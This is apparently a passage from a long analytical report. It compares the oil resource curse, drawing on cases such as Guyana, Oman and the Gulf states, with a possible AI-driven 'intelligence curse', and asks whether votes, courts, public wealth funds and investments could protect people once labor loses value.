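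Swenson and Schmoll (2026), in *Ballots over Barrels*, doubt that oil was the main cause. They interviewed 11 politicians, diplomats and other experts and examined data on spending, jobs and democracy. Most interviewees thought oil might have added to the temptation but blamed distrust between the parties and weak commitment to democratic rules. One, a former auditor general, said, "oil or no oil, the problem would have been the same." Granger's party had rigged elections decades earlier, when there was no oil to win.

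Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not fundamentally transformed Guyana's politics. They found few signs of the usual mechanisms. Police spending had grown more slowly than the total budget. The share of workers in government jobs had risen only from 22 percent in late 2017 to 23 percent in early 2021, whereas 80 to 90 percent of Kuwaiti and Emirati citizens work for the state.

There is good historical evidence that oil didn't cause the 2020 crisis, but it is too early to say what effect oil will have. The figure for government jobs stops only about a year after production began. Since then, the government has loosened the limits on spending from its oil fund, made university free, cut electricity bills and handed out $1,000 cash grants. It won a larger majority in 2025. Oil money may be buying loyalty, or an elected government may be giving voters what they wanted, and so far the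 two would look much the same.

Guyana's experience also casts doubt on a popular remedy, a fund with strict limits on withdrawals. Guyana set one up in 2019, following international advice, but a new government rewrote the law two years later. Swenson and Schmoll point out that politicians who control parliament can change the rules of a fund that is supposed to restrain them.

### Does oil make people poorer?

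Ross has little doubt that oil made countries with as much of it as Saudi Arabia much richer. For a country with a more moderate amount, such as Nigeria, he thinks the effect on income is unclear and may depend on how well its government worked before the oil arrived.

Higher incomes also complicate the question about democracy, because richer countries tend to be more democratic. Michael Herb estimated what oil states' incomes would have been without oil, and the usual level of democracy at those incomes. He concluded that oil's harm to democracy and the benefit of the extra income may cancel out. Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad used a different method and found that the harm was larger. The net effect on democracy is therefore less certain than the finding that oil money helps autocrats survive.

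The same problem distorts research on public services. Suppose a country has an income of $15,000 per person but would have only $3,000 without oil. A study that adjusts for income compares its schools with those in other countries at $15,000, many of which spent generations building good schools. The oil state looks bad even if its schools are better than they would have been without oil. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, note that most studies find that oil harms health and education, but many of these adjust for income in this way. A few that avoid the mistake find that oil helps.

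### Why Oman built schools and Equatorial Guinea did not

An average can hide opposite results in individual countries. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource rents. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and in each country one autocrat then held power for decades.

In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, well below the regional average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people still lived in extreme poverty. Child mortality usually counts deaths before the age of five, while infant mortality counts only those before the age of one, so comparing the same measure in both countries would make the gap at least as wide.

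Rentier state theory predicts that oil-rich rulers will be generous to keep people quiet. Other theories predict neglect, because a ruler who doesn't need a productive population gains little from educating it, and educated people may organize against him. Each prediction fits Oman at a different time.

Oman's oil boom began in the 1960s under Sultan Said bin Taimur, who refused to share the money. In 1968 he allotted 75 percent of his budget to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it "educated the people."

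By then, a rebellion that began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965 had become a Marxist movement to overthrow the whole regime. Its members complained most about poverty in a country with growing oil revenue. In 1970 a second group attacked targets in the north, and British officials and local elites feared that the government would fall. That July, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed his father with British help.

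Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. Total spending more than doubled by 1971 and rose another 70 percent in 1972. Oman had three schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973. Qaboos also expanded the army, which defeated the rebels by 1976. Oil revenue was growing fast enough to fund both the army and public services.

Eibl and Hertog's general theory, drawn from this history, is that oil-rich rulers keep most of the money for themselves and their allies when left alone. They pay for broad welfare when an organized mass movement threatens to take over the central government, because they could lose everything and have the money to win over the movement's supporters. A separatist movement doesn't have the same effect, since better schools across the country won't satisfy people who want their own country. Rulers without oil may also want to buy support, but often can't pay for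 both welfare and security.

British archives support this account of Qaboos's motives, because diplomats recorded in confidence that he saw rapid development as essential to stability. But Britain was also pushing for rapid development, so Oman alone can't show what a ruler would do without a foreign patron.

Eibl and Hertog tested the theory on countries around the world, comparing those that faced a serious mass movement with statistically similar countries that did not. In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher over the 15 years after a threat to the central government emerged, and access to education and health care became more equal. The results for primary schools were mixed. Eibl and Hertog found no consistent improvement after separatist threats or in countries without oil.

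Other research suggests that the kind of threat and the ruler's prospects also matter. Nimah Mazaheri found that oil was associated with better welfare provision when protests were peaceful and worse provision when they were violent, though he studied year-to-year changes rather than changes over decades. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* presents evidence that oil does most harm to children's health in autocracies whose leaders expect to lose power soon, because they spend oil money on their supporters instead of public services. A revolt could therefore make a ruler more generous or more selfish, depending on whether he thinks he can survive it. Qaboos, who took power at 29 and ruled for almost 50 years, may have expected to survive.

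Oman is a clear case of people gaining a great deal from a government that hardly needed their work or taxes. They could threaten the government's survival, and they gained schools and hospitals but not the power to replace the sultan. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which a lasting threat of revolt can produce a welfare state without democracy.

The services also outlasted the rebellion by decades. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programs tend to continue once they exist, partly because cutting them would give the government's opponents something to organize around. But this still depends on the ruler fearing his opponents. Under their theory, a ruler who can easily put down any revolt has no reason to start such programs and little reason to keep them.

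## How far income from AI resembles income from oil

Drago and Laine think that AI able to do most work will be more like coal or oil than like the plow or the steam engine. It takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and those who profit from it won't need ordinary people to bring in revenue. Drago and Laine therefore expect governments to neglect their citizens, as the worst oil states do.

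The table compares oil and AI on eight features that could affect politics. "Stronger" means the feature would make a government funded by AI less dependent on its people than an oil state is.

| Feature | Oil | AI | Effect compared with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the rent | Mostly governments, since the 1970s | Mostly private companies so far | Weaker for now |
| Whether the source can move | Oil fields can't | Software and profits can, data centers can't | Weaker |
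| Whether it runs out | Yes, over decades | The technology doesn't, but one company's lead can end in months | Unknown |
| Price swings | Large and sudden | Hard to predict | Unknown |
| Number of producers | Dozens of countries | A few companies, mostly American or Chinese | Stronger in those two countries, unknown elsewhere |
| Reliance on foreign buyers | High for most exporters | Lower, because the US is a large market for its own AI | Weaker for now |
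| Whether other work survives | Mostly | Hardly any, under full intelligence abundance | Stronger |
| Institutions when the income arrives | Often young or autocratic | An old democracy in the US, one-party rule in China | Weaker in the US, about the same in China |

### Governments don't yet collect most of the money

Oil began to hold back democracy only after governments took the rent from foreign companies in the 1970s, according to Andersen and Ross. They point out that governments also gained control over how the money moved. A government with a national oil company could sell the oil itself instead of taxing a foreign firm, and many rulers used these companies to hand out favors in secret.

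Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012), in *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers wrongly treated state ownership as a fixed feature of oil. Most had studied the period from the late 1960s to the early 1990s, when states owned most of the oil industry in the developing world. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states chose different forms of ownership. Jones Luong and Weinthal think this helps explain why those states' tax systems and economies diverged.

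If the resource curse depends on governments capturing rents, today's AI income doesn't meet that condition. Governments mostly get ordinary taxes from AI companies, and some of those companies have no profits to tax. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want the state to own part of them partly as insurance, because they are struggling to become profitable.

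Competition also limits how much rent there is to capture. Suppose a customer would pay $100 for a job that one AI company can do for $10 and its closest rival can do for $12. The cheaper company can't charge more than $12, so it earns $2 of rent and the customer gains $88. Without a rival, it could charge $100 and earn $90. Oil is different because cheap oil is scarce. A country that can pump a barrel for $15 still sells it for $70, since the world also needs oil that costs much more to produce. In AI, the scarce input has been chips, and the chip designer Nvidia made a profit of about $73 billion on $130 billion of sales in the year to January 2025.

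Governments may soon take a larger share. In June 2026, President Trump said the US government might take direct stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Sam Altman has suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Fortune's *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans support making AI companies share stock with a public fund.

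Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. His bill would create a fund worth about $7 trillion that could initially pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list, and they would vote the public's shares.

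Even the Sanders fund would not make the United States a rentier state at first. A 5 percent return on $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or about 7 percent of what the federal government now raises. Altman's 5 percent stake in the same companies would bring in a tenth of that. Drago and Laine put oil's share of state revenue at about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. To supply 30 percent of federal revenue, the Sanders fund would have to earn more than six times that $350 billion if other revenue stayed the same, but other revenue would fall if wages collapsed. Public ownership and heavy taxes on AI, both popular remedies for lost wages, could therefore meet the condition for a resource curse.

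Some autocracies are already investing in AI. *地缘政治变局推动主权基金变身“国家战略引擎”！加速布局AI与半导体* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, describes a study by Spain's IE University. The study found that state-owned investment funds made $404 billion of publicly disclosed direct investments in the 18 months to December 2025, about a third of it in AI. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX backed OpenAI, and Qatar's fund joined a $13 billion investment round in Anthropic. If these stakes paid off, the rulers of both countries would have another large source of foreign income that didn't require taxing their citizens.

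Private ownership can also be dangerous. Iran nationalized its British-owned oil industry in 1951, and two years later Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister responsible. The main danger from privately owned AI may likewise be that companies gain power over governments. There is little about this danger in the research on oil-funded states.

### Wells stay put, but software can leave

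An oil company has the most leverage over a government before it drills. Once it has spent $10 billion on a field that will produce for 30 years, the government can raise its taxes, and the company will usually keep pumping because it can't take the wells with it. Economists call this the *obsolescing bargain*. Jones Luong and Weinthal say it helped shift bargaining power from foreign investors to governments during the period of nationalization.

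A government would find it harder to take a large share of an AI company's profits than of an oil company's. If a data center's chips last five years, the company decides every few years whether to replace them, and it can put the new ones in another country. It can also move its profits without moving any machines. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinationals can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A state is therefore less likely to become rich enough from AI to ignore its citizens, but more likely to depend on companies that can leave.

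Swings in the oil price sometimes give citizens of oil states a chance to win political reforms. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and Algeria's government cut spending. Riots followed in 1988, and the government legalized opposition parties the next year, although in 1992 the army cancelled an election that Islamists were about to win. If AI income grew steadily, citizens would get fewer such chances. But an AI company can lose much of its income when a rival releases a better model, so a government that relied on one or two companies might have an even less stable budget than Algeria's.

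Andersen and Ross counted 49 countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person in 2006. Far fewer could live on income from AI, because nearly all the leading models that Irwin and colleagues list come from American or Chinese companies. Other governments could lose their taxes on wages without gaining much rent from AI. Countries that import oil are not a good precedent for this, because they still have workers to tax.

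Selling oil abroad lets a government prosper while its people are poor. Kuwait could export its oil even if no Kuwaiti could afford any. American AI companies sell partly to American businesses, whose customers are mostly Americans, so poverty at home would reduce their sales. This difference would disappear if companies and governments came to buy most of what the economy produced.

### Would AI's effect be stronger than oil's?

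Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse because AI doesn't run out, keeps improving, and can replace officials and soldiers.

The fear of running out gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, which need educated workers. Drago and Laine point to Saudi Arabia, which has given women more freedom while trying to diversify its economy. But this fear has restrained rulers only weakly. Saudi Arabia's reserves would last more than 60 years at the current rate of production, longer than any king can expect to reign. The government announced its diversification plan in 2016, after the oil price fell, and in 2020 it tripled the sales tax to 15 percent without creating an elected parliament. Peru's government relied on income from guano, a fertilizer made of bird droppings. It abolished other taxes in the 1850s, borrowed heavily and defaulted in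 1876.

No single owner of AI has an inexhaustible source of income, because customers can leave once a rival releases a better model. One reader of Drago and Laine's work objected that AI companies could never become rentiers, because they would have to spend everything on staying ahead of competitors. The reader thought this would probably be even worse for ordinary people, because a rentier who didn't care about them would at least have little interest in the potato field that might feed them for another winter. So although AI as a technology doesn't run out, this adds little to the case that its curse would be stronger than oil's.

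AI's constant improvement is a better reason. A barrel of oil holds the same energy as in 1970, while AI can take over more kinds of work each year. Oil can hurt a country's other industries by raising the value of its currency, which makes its other exports more expensive. But oil states still have shopkeepers, builders and teachers who earn their own living and could fund an opposition party or a newspaper. Under full intelligence abundance, most people would have no earnings to do this with.

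Another reader pointed out that improvements in AI could also make people cheaper to support, so a few generous owners might be enough to keep everyone comfortable. If the cost of a decent life fell from $10,000 to $500 a year, supporting 300 million people would cost $150 billion a year instead of $3 trillion. But housing and food might not get that cheap, and people would still depend on whoever was paying.

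Drago and Laine's argument about officials and soldiers is the most convincing. Iran's shah fell despite his oil revenue. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut production by more than half, and the following February army commanders declared themselves neutral, which left him and his last prime minister without defenders. Rulers like him need people to produce the oil and to defend the government. Machines that could do both jobs would remove the threat of strikes and military defections, two of the main ways in which oil states have fallen.

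Machines that can replace soldiers would make repression easier for any ruler, including one who lives on ordinary taxes. They are therefore a separate danger from an intelligence curse, though the two could arrive together. Research on oil states can't show how large this danger is, because every oil state studied so far has had human soldiers.

### Poor countries in the argument, richer ones in the data

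The comparison with oil can lead writers to claims that the facts don't support. Irwin and colleagues write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, yet "most of their citizens live in abject poverty." They give this as an example of what happens when states lose the incentive to look after their people.

This is false for Saudi Arabia. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, while Saudi Arabia produces about $35,000 per person each year. An average can hide a lot of poverty, and the Saudi government publishes little about it. In the early 2010s, journalists reported estimates that as many as four million Saudis, roughly a fifth of citizens, lived on less than about $530 a month. That is a serious problem in a rich country, but $530 a month is nearly six times the World Bank's line. The claim is also implausible for Oman, which produces about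 $20,000 per person each year and had cut child mortality to under 1 percent by 2010.

Venezuela is a poor example of a state that neglects its people because it has plenty of oil money, since Venezuelans became destitute as their government lost that money. Poverty fell during the oil boom of the 2000s. Between 2015 and 2021, oil production dropped by about three-quarters, after years of mismanagement and then American sanctions. A survey by Venezuelan universities found in 2021 that about three-quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty, meaning they couldn't afford enough food.

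Anyone who expects an intelligence curse to look like mass hunger could miss a more likely danger, which is that people live comfortably on AI income but have no power over their government. People in Saudi Arabia and Oman have schools and hospitals but can't vote out their rulers.

Drago and Laine's comparison of Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo is also misleading. They note that Congo has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, while nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day, but untapped minerals bring in no revenue. By Drago and Laine's figures, mining supplies about a third of the Congolese government's income, which works out at roughly $30 per person a year. Norway's government gets more than $10,000 per person from oil and gas. Congo is therefore a poor test of what a state does with large rents.

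One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways, and that the usual story doesn't show that good institutions alone saved Norway. A reply cited Terry Lynn Karl's argument that a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions, unless it has done much of its state-building beforehand. Karl's argument supports the general idea that revenue affects politics, but comparing two countries with such different histories can't show how large that effect is.

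Another reader pointed out that many failed rentier states were poor or badly organized before they found their resource. A government can leave a village without a school more easily than it can close a school that families already use. Rich democracies would enter an AI boom with schools and pensions already in place and voters used to having them, so they are unlikely to become like Equatorial Guinea quickly. But these expectations protect people only while the government fears their anger or needs their votes.

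### Gulf citizens and the people who work for them

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates may offer a better comparison than Congo. Nearly nine in ten residents of each are foreigners, who do most of the work. Citizens receive free education and health care and help with housing, and many have undemanding government jobs. If AI made intelligence abundant, machines would do the work that migrants do in the Gulf, and people might live as Gulf citizens do.

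The position of these citizens suggests that a state can support people generously for decades even when it needs little of their labor or tax. It also suggests that people whose income depends on their legal status rather than on work have a lot to lose if the state takes that status away. In May 2024, Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. His government has since stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, and with it their claim to many benefits.

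Gulf rulers also still have reason to fear their citizens. When revolts spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Bahrain's rulers, who had less oil money, put down mass protests with the help of Saudi and Emirati forces. Gulf rulers may therefore spend money on their citizens partly to prevent unrest, and a government with reliable machine soldiers might stop doing so.

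Population size also makes the comparison less hopeful. Qatar divides the income from one of the world's largest gas fields among only a few hundred thousand citizens. Larger countries would need far more income to give everyone the same standard of living, though very productive AI might generate it.

The experience of migrant workers in the Gulf shows that being economically necessary does not guarantee good treatment. Gulf economies would stop without them, but employers can easily replace individual workers, and governments can deport those who strike. AI would remove even the leverage they have as a group.

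### New allies for autocrats

AI could also strengthen rulers without giving the state much rent. In the interview *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist Kaire (2026) argues that new sources of wealth let autocrats bring in new allies and weaken established elites, such as party officials and generals. Kaire's own research is about dictatorships that opened their economies to private business. About half became more repressive afterward, often because leaders cracked down on the opposition to reassure insiders who felt threatened by the reforms.

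Kaire sees China as the most relevant case for AI. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI companies that share Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. If the new AI elite owes its success to Xi, it could give him another base of support and reduce his need to accommodate older elites. Kaire stresses that nobody knows yet how far this will go.

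An autocrat could do this while the profits stayed private, as long as he decided who got chips, licenses and contracts. So AI money could free a ruler from restraint even without the condition drawn from oil, that the state must capture the rent. The effect on ordinary people is also less obvious than in rentier state theory. In Kaire's account, leaders often repress the opposition to please powerful insiders, so a leader with weaker insiders would have one less reason for repression. But fewer people around him could remove him.

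### What to watch for

Drago and Laine would take it as a warning sign if state revenue in rich democracies started to look more like that of Saudi Arabia, Norway or Congo than like today's average. This is worth tracking, but Norway has had such revenue for decades and remains a democracy. It would be more worrying if the government could also collect the money without the legislature's consent, few citizens had any other income, and the police and army needed hardly any people.

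Evidence from oil supports this mechanism and gives some idea of when it operates, but it can't be used to forecast the effects of AI. Andersen and Ross linked a large rise in oil income to a fall of 1 to 4.7 points in a country's democracy score. It would be meaningless to multiply those figures by ten and predict a fall of 10 to 47 points if AI brought in ten times as much income, because the estimates come from countries where people still did most of the work and from money that went mainly to governments.

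## Votes, law and ownership when labor no longer counts

Millions of people in rich countries do no paid work but still vote, own homes and win lawsuits, including retired people, people with severe disabilities and people who live on investments. Pensioners may even have more political influence than workers. Social Security, the main US pension program, takes up about a fifth of the federal budget, yet few politicians dare to propose cuts. Retired people are the best counterexample to the claim that people lose power when their labor loses value, because they suggest that everyone might be able to keep their rights without being needed.

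### Who protects pensioners?

The usual reply is that pensioners live among people who are still needed. Workers pay for most pensions and accept the cost partly because they expect to grow old and partly because they care about their parents. A government that stopped paying would anger workers as well as pensioners, but under full intelligence abundance there would be no workers to object.

History lends this reply some support. Until 1918, British people who accepted poor relief, the welfare of the time, lost the right to vote. When Parliament introduced state pensions in 1908, it had to specify that drawing one would not disqualify anyone from voting. So people in Britain who live on public money have had a secure right to vote for only about a century, and throughout that time most other adults of working age have had jobs.

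Relatives can also fail to protect people. By August 1941, a Nazi program had killed about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers. Hitler then ordered a halt after families and clergy objected, at a time when he needed public support for the war. But doctors went on killing patients more discreetly until 1945.

The weakness in this reply is that pensioners today are a minority who depend on other people's goodwill, whereas if AI did all the work, everyone would be in their position, including judges and police officers. There would be no working majority to resent paying for people without jobs, and nearly the whole population would want to protect them. Whether the population could do so against the people who controlled the AI would depend on its votes, its courts and what it owned.

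### What makes a government obey a vote

An election restrains a government only if officials count the votes honestly, the loser leaves office and the winner can carry out new policies. None of this requires voters to have jobs, but someone has to stop a ruler who ignores the result. So far that has meant officials and soldiers who refuse to help him, or crowds that he fears. Votes therefore depend indirectly on people being economically necessary. A ruler whose machines counted the ballots and policed the streets could ignore an election without anyone's cooperation.

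In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix describes democracy as a bargain that each side keeps as long as ending elections would hurt it more than losing one. Surveillance and robotic police could make elections easier to end. Boix still thinks rich democracies are unlikely to collapse. He counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. He argues that rich people in rich countries can pay higher taxes without much hardship, and that politicians who want to be reelected have reason to help voters harmed by a new technology.

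This is good evidence that ordinary shocks rarely destroy rich democracies, but all of those democracies needed their workers. Their high incomes came mostly from educated people's work, so we can't tell from the record whether wealth alone would protect elections. Boix also warns that elections correct problems only if money hasn't captured the politicians. The richest 0.01 percent of American households supplied 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40 percent in 2012.

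Even an honest election may achieve little when a government depends on money from outsiders. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected their creditors' bailout terms, which included pension cuts. Eight days later, with Greece's banks close to running out of cash, the government accepted similar terms. A country that lived on payments from a few foreign AI companies could be in the same position.

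Duvenaud expects that voters will often be unable to get the protection from AI that they vote for. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he predicted that politicians would promise to protect people from AI but would have no workable way to slow automation, because any country that slowed it would fall behind. Voters would then elect someone else, who would face the same pressure. As an example, he said that no country that built nuclear weapons had held a referendum on them.

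Duvenaud also thinks people who live on state payments would have less reason to defend one another's rights. If a country divides $1 trillion a year among 100 million citizens, each gets $10,000. Stripping 10 million of them of citizenship would raise everyone else's payment to $11,111. If those 10 million people had jobs and each paid $15,000 in taxes, expelling them would cost the treasury $150 billion a year. He acknowledges that citizens might unite to demand a larger total, which would benefit all of them.

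### Forty defeats for data centers

Local ballot measures on data centers have given American voters at least one workable way to slow the AI industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 such measures in 10 states on November 3, 2026. Voters went against data centers in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

*Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives a more mixed breakdown than CNBC, which described all 41 measures as proposed restrictions. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Nine of these 40 results were only advisory.

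The voters worried about water, electricity and noise, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). They used their power over local land and didn't need to threaten a strike or a boycott. The companies hardly needed them as workers, since data centers create fewer local jobs than their advocates claim, as PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* notes. So these votes are evidence that people can restrain an industry that doesn't depend on their labor.

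But the towns could afford to refuse because their residents had other income. Suppose a town raises $20 million a year from people who work there, and a data center would pay it another $10 million. If the town refuses, it can still run its schools. If wages collapsed and the $20 million fell to $2 million, the data center's offer would be five times the town's other revenue. The same voters might then approve the project, or their council might find a way to approve it without their consent.

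Developers can also build elsewhere. Earlier in 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose by about two to one to require voter approval of tax breaks for large projects. The vote came too late to affect a $15 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle already under way, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*.

State governments could override local bans on data centers, as some have done with local limits on housing. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that they probably won't, because data centers are so unpopular. Trapnell cites a poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new ones, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after calling his opponent "the face of data centers." For now, state politicians' fear of losing elections gives local votes some protection. This is evidence that state elections can protect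 local votes, but not that they would do so under a government that could safely ignore both.

### Courts need someone to enforce their rulings

A court can force a government to help people who have very little to offer it. In 2011, the US Supreme Court upheld an order requiring California to cut its prison population by tens of thousands, because overcrowding had left prisoners without adequate medical care. The prisoners couldn't vote, but the state met the target by 2015.

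In 1832, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and the federal government didn't enforce it. In 1838, American soldiers forced the Cherokee to move west, and about 4,000 Cherokee died. They had treaties, a written constitution and a favorable judgment, but Georgians wanted their land and had little use for their labor.

Judges have no army, so both outcomes depended on whether officials obeyed. California's may have done so out of respect for the law, from fear of voters, or because businesses avoid places where governments ignore courts. AI companies will also want courts that enforce contracts, but a state can provide those without protecting everyone else. Ernst Fraenkel, a lawyer who practiced in Berlin until 1938, described in *The Dual State* (1941) how Nazi Germany kept courts running for ordinary commercial disputes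 while its police ignored the law when they dealt with Jews and political opponents.

Property law can even protect AI projects from voters. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) describes a dispute in Trenton, Ohio, where about 80 percent of voters approved a ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. The developer Prologis, which was already building a 250-megawatt data center there, sued the city nine days after the vote. It argued that its permits and spending gave it property rights that the ban couldn't take away.

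A federal judge in Tennessee threw out a developer's challenge to another local ban, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about which property right it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The developer can sue again. If Prologis wins in Trenton, it will be because a company's existing rights legally outweigh a later vote. The same principle could protect ordinary people's savings from a future government.

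### New York writes rules for AI developers

Legislatures have also begun to regulate AI companies directly. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The law still depends partly on New Yorkers being economically necessary. New York can fine a company that employs none of them, but its power over a company based elsewhere comes mostly from the company's wish to do business in the state. If New Yorkers' purchases were worth almost nothing, such a company could leave instead of complying. A national government that controls the land under the data centers would be harder to escape.

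The fines are also small. New York's legislature approved up to $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated this down to $1 million before signing the bill. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The act is good evidence that lawmakers can still impose rules on AI companies, but weaker evidence that those rules can cost the companies much. Its main value may be the information it gives legislators, judges, voters and others who can act on it.

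### Could everyone live on investments?

People who live on investments already have an income that doesn't depend on anyone needing their work. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could manage such investments well, so investors wouldn't need financial skill to share in the growth. Barnett is similarly hopeful about income from investments. If they are right, people could lose their wages and still live comfortably as shareholders.

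Many people would start with almost nothing to invest. According to the Federal Reserve, 58 percent of American families owned stock in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and half of those held less than about $52,000. At a return of 4 percent, $52,000 would bring in $2,080 a year. If AI made the stock ten times as valuable, a family with that much could live modestly on $20,800 a year, but the 42 percent who owned none would still have no income from stock. Davidson himself expects ownership to become very concentrated.

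Capital may also give its owners more power than it does now. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* points out that talent is currently hard to buy with money. A billionaire who wants a new drug or a political movement has to find gifted people and persuade them to help. If AI could supply the talent, he would only have to pay for it.

Living on capital is riskier without wages to fall back on, as Duvenaud has argued, and governments have taken savings before. In 2008, Argentina nationalized more than $20 billion that workers had put into private pension accounts and gave the workers claims on the state pension system instead. Those workers could still earn wages and save afterward.

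Duvenaud has also pointed out that the law kept most Americans and Canadians from investing in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI while they were private. By the time such a company sells shares to the public, its early investors may already have made most of the gains. Better AI investment advisers wouldn't solve this problem, because the law would still keep most people from investing early.

### The aristocrats who missed the Industrial Revolution

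Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital would keep humans in control, even if they began with all of it. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge compares humanity to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who had most of the wealth and political power when industrialization began and could have bought the new factories and railways. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocrats had become minor figures in most industrial countries.

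Owning property may not protect people once their labor no longer counts, partly because the most valuable kind of property can change. It changed from land to factories, and it could change again, perhaps to computing power or AI systems. Investors can't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth may come from companies too new to be in any index fund. Owners also struggle to control managers who know the business better than they do, and they would struggle even more with AI managers that think faster.

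Millidge's main argument is that newcomers dilute the original owners' share of the economy. If the economy renews itself in rounds and newcomers capture 1 percent of the wealth in each, the original owners still have about 37 percent after 100 rounds. If newcomers capture half each time, the original owners have less than 1 percent after seven. Millidge thinks that established owners today probably keep less than half of the value of new growth, and that faster growth would shorten each round.

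However, this makes humans poorer as a group only if the newcomers are AI systems that can own property. If the law doesn't allow that, the new wealth goes to other humans, such as the founders of AI companies. In that case, Millidge's argument is a good reason for ordinary savers to worry, but a weaker reason to think all humans would lose out. One reader added that if AI systems were reliably loyal, human owners might keep most of their capital, much as the aristocrats would have if many of the industrialists had been working for them.

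Other readers objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich. One reply was that this counts only the few families that kept their estates. In 1768, Spain alone had 722,000 nobles, or 7 to 8 percent of its population, and most of their descendants don't live on rents. Millidge agrees that people could become much better off while their share of the economy shrinks, and expects human political power to last longer than human economic power.

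Britain's landowners also lost political power while many were still rich. In 1909, the House of Lords, which they dominated, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two years later, an elected government with the king's backing passed the Parliament Act, which took away the Lords' power to block budgets. Ordinary people with a few shares each would have even less influence over a government that didn't need their votes.

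### Four ways to replace the leverage of labor

Several proposals try to give people security or power that would outlast their value as workers. They differ in how easily someone could undo them.

| Proposal | What it offers in place of today's leverage | Who could undo it | When it must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology that keeps people productive | A longer period in which employers need people | Any employer that finds AI alone cheaper | Before employers switch |
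| Public wealth funds or shares of computing power | Income that doesn't depend on work | A legislature, or whoever controls the fund or the machines | Before most people lose their wages |
| Rules that are hard to repeal | Rights that a simple majority can't remove | A large majority, or officials who ignore the rules | While people can still win concessions |
| AI trained to refuse unlawful orders | Refusal by soldiers and officials | Whoever can retrain the AI, replace it or change the law | Before machines replace soldiers and officials |

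**Keeping people productive.** In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that make workers better at their jobs instead of agents that replace them. They suggest easier ways for people to direct AI, and models that small businesses can train on their local knowledge. They admit this is no permanent fix, but think it would give people time to organize and acquire a stake in the AI economy.

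The time may be shorter than they hoped. They wrote that, on the trend at the time, AI would need almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability. The length of tasks AI could handle was then doubling every seven months. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would cut the wait to about three and a half years.

In chess, for years after computers could beat the world champion, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the person added almost nothing. If the same happens in other work, employers could drop the people who work with AI without anyone repealing a law or breaking a promise.

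For the longer term, Drago and Laine imagine that each person has an AI agent that reflects her judgment and earns money for her. The state would tax her income, so it would still have a reason to want her to prosper. But if her judgment no longer improved the agent's work, customers could hire an identical agent without paying her a share. Her income would then depend on a law that reserved some work for such agents, or on data that nobody else could get.

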